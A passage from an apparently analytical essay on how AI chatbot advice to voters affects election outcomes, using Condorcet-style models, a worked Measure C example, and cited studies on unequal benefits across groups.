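A few followers help, because they add a well-informed opinion to the vote and the other voters can still overrule it. Once there are 25 followers, the others can hardly ever outvote them, even though three-quarters of the electorate never consulted the assistant.

In a very large electorate, independent voters can overrule a mistaken assistant only if its followers make up less than 1 − 1/(2p) of all voters, where p is the probability that an independent voter is right. The limit is about 9 percent if p is 55 percent, and about 2 percent if p is 51 percent. By Pew's figures, about 3 percent of American adults wanted a chatbot's help in choosing whom to vote for in 2026. On the model's assumptions, that is too few to decide a race that other voters understand fairly well, but it could be enough to decide a school board election in which nearly everyone else is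 guessing.

Those 3 percent don't all use the same chatbot, and they don't all follow its advice. If three assistants each advised a third of the electorate and were each right 72 percent of the time, with independent errors, the majority would be right 81 percent of the time. Real chatbots are less independent. Five of six models gave the same outdated deadline in Arizona, and models from several companies recommended the same small party to left-leaning Japanese profiles.

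### Voters already share their mistakes

Comparing the assistant only with 101 independent voters would be unfair, because real voters have never been independent. Bartels points out that when millions of people misunderstand the same fact or see the same vivid advertisement, their errors don't cancel. In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people off the beaches of New Jersey. President Woodrow Wilson could hardly have prevented the attacks, but that autumn he lost as much as 10 percent of his expected vote in the towns where they happened. In a race for governor of Texas, a large television ad purchase raised a candidate's support by seven points the next day, but the effect was gone within another two days.

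Suppose a county's majorities are right only 65 percent of the time because voters see the same advertisements and news reports. If everyone then follows an assistant that is right 72 percent of the time, the majorities will be right 7 points more often. Whether an assistant makes an electorate choose worse depends partly on its accuracy and partly on whether it makes voters' errors more alike than they already were.

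Chatbots could make voters' errors more alike or less alike. An advertisement is the same for everyone, while two people who ask a chatbot about Measure C may get different answers because they ask different questions. But if the chatbot has the repayment period wrong, it may give both of them the same false figure in different words.

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2026), in *Generative AI voting*, provide some evidence that an AI system's errors can partly cancel out. They gave six language models descriptions of real people and had the models vote in those people's place. The votes covered three American elections and a 2023 ballot in Aarau, Switzerland, in which residents chose local projects to fund. In the Swiss ballot, the models often got individuals' choices wrong but came much closer to the list of winning projects. They came closest under rules that give each group of voters a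 proportional share of the budget.

Majumdar and colleagues measured how well the models copied people's votes, not whether those votes were correct. Still, a model that starts from each person's own views doesn't have to make everyone err in the same direction. Users' errors are less likely to cancel out if they say little about themselves and just ask who the best candidate is.

### When voters want different things

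Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have the same right answer for everyone, such as whether new pipes would reduce the county's repair bills. It doesn't apply to whether clean water is worth a given tax increase, because voters differ in how much they value clean water and lower taxes.

A better benchmark for such a vote is the result the county would get if everyone voted correctly by their own values. Even by this benchmark, an assistant can help voters on both sides and still make the result worse. Suppose 520 of 1,000 voters would support Measure C with full information and 480 would oppose it. Without the assistant, three-quarters of each side vote correctly.

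| | Supporters voting correctly | Opponents voting correctly | All correct votes | Yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 390 of 520 (75%) | 360 of 480 (75%) | 750 | 510 |
| With the assistant | 416 of 520 (80%) | 432 of 480 (90%) | 848 | 464 |

Without the assistant, 390 supporters vote yes and 120 opponents vote yes by mistake, so the measure passes, as it should. The assistant leads 98 more people to vote correctly, but it helps opponents more than supporters. The errors no longer offset each other, and the measure fails.

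This can happen even if the assistant is unbiased and says nothing false. Opponents might mostly be homeowners who are used to reading tax documents and ask precise questions, while supporters are mostly tenants who have never had to read them. If researchers reported only that correct votes rose from 75 to 85 percent, the assistant would look like a clear success. To find the problem, they would have to compare how much it helped each group.

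### Who gains the most

The trials give some reason to hope that assistants help the people who know least. BallotBot led less-informed people who had seen their quiz scores to ask for 6 cents less to answer another question.

But the evidence that they benefit more than others is fairly weak. Among better-informed people who had seen their scores, the price rose by 1 cent. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 5 cents, so the difference between the groups only just exceeds what chance could easily produce. Ash and colleagues sorted people by how familiar they said they were with the measure, which people can misjudge. And although a lower price shows that learning seems less of a burden, it doesn't show that anyone voted better.

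In ordinary use, people have to seek out an assistant before it can help them, and those who know least may not do so. Voting advice applications and official guides already have this problem. In the BallotBot trial, whose participants were mostly well educated, only 54 percent of those who had received the guide said they usually or always read it. Chatbots might do better because many people already have one open for other reasons, but someone who takes no interest in an election is unlikely to ask about it.

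People who ask chatbots about the news may also benefit unequally. Jaidka and Furniturewala report in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* that searching for news with a chatbot can widen the gap between men's and women's political knowledge. The 922 participants, from the United States and India, answered questions about the news and then worked through articles with a chatbot tutor. Only about a third were women, and about 95 percent of the Indian participants had a master's degree or doctorate, so the result may not hold for ordinary voters. Jaidka and Furniturewala also found that both Google News and a ChatGPT-based news search returned less relevant articles about low-income countries.

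The knowledge gap between men and women can widen even when both groups learn more. If men's scores rose from 60 to 70 percent and women's from 50 to 55, the gap would grow from 10 to 15 points. Whether that is progress depends on how much the distribution of knowledge matters.

### Should the worst-informed count for more?

Suppose Assistant A raises the rate of correct voting by 8 percentage points among the better-informed half of the electorate and by 2 among the less-informed half. Assistant B raises it by 2 points among the better-informed half and by 6 among the less-informed half. If everyone counts equally, A is better, with an average gain of 5 points against B's 4. B is better if gains among the less-informed half count more than 1.5 times as much as gains among the better-informed half. If they count double, for example, B's weighted average gain is 4.7 points against A's 4.

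One argument for the extra weight is that less-informed people's opinions represent them worst to begin with. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that in Althaus's simulations, full information changed the opinions of poor people, rural people and high-school dropouts more than those of affluent people, city dwellers and college graduates.

The effect on the election result is another reason to check who gains from an assistant's help, but not a reason to always favour the same group. In the Measure C example, the county made the wrong choice because the assistant helped one side more than the other. When less-informed people want different things from everyone else, helping them more can bring the result closer to the one the whole electorate would reach with full information. But it can also move the result further away. If the better-informed side makes more mistakes on a particular measure, perhaps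 because it has seen a misleading advertisement, reaching the fully informed result may depend on helping that side.

Extra weight also risks counting the same disadvantage twice. People who know least usually have the most room to improve, so an assistant that reaches them already scores higher on an unweighted average. Justifying extra weight requires the further claim that a correct vote matters more when it comes from someone whose interests politicians tend to neglect. That is a reasonable view about fairness rather than a fact about information, and people who think every vote should count equally will reject it.

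Any extra weight for less-informed voters should apply to their gains and losses, not to the gap between groups. An assistant that confused well-informed voters and had no effect on anyone else would narrow the gap without helping anybody. Researchers should also group people by what they knew before using the assistant. If they grouped them afterwards, the people who had learned the most would no longer count as less-informed, and the assistant would seem to have done little for the less-informed group.

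A modest extra weight seems fair when two assistants have similar average effects, but it shouldn't be heavy enough to justify large losses among everyone else. No experiment can determine its exact size, so researchers should publish the results for each group before combining them, so that readers can apply a different weight.
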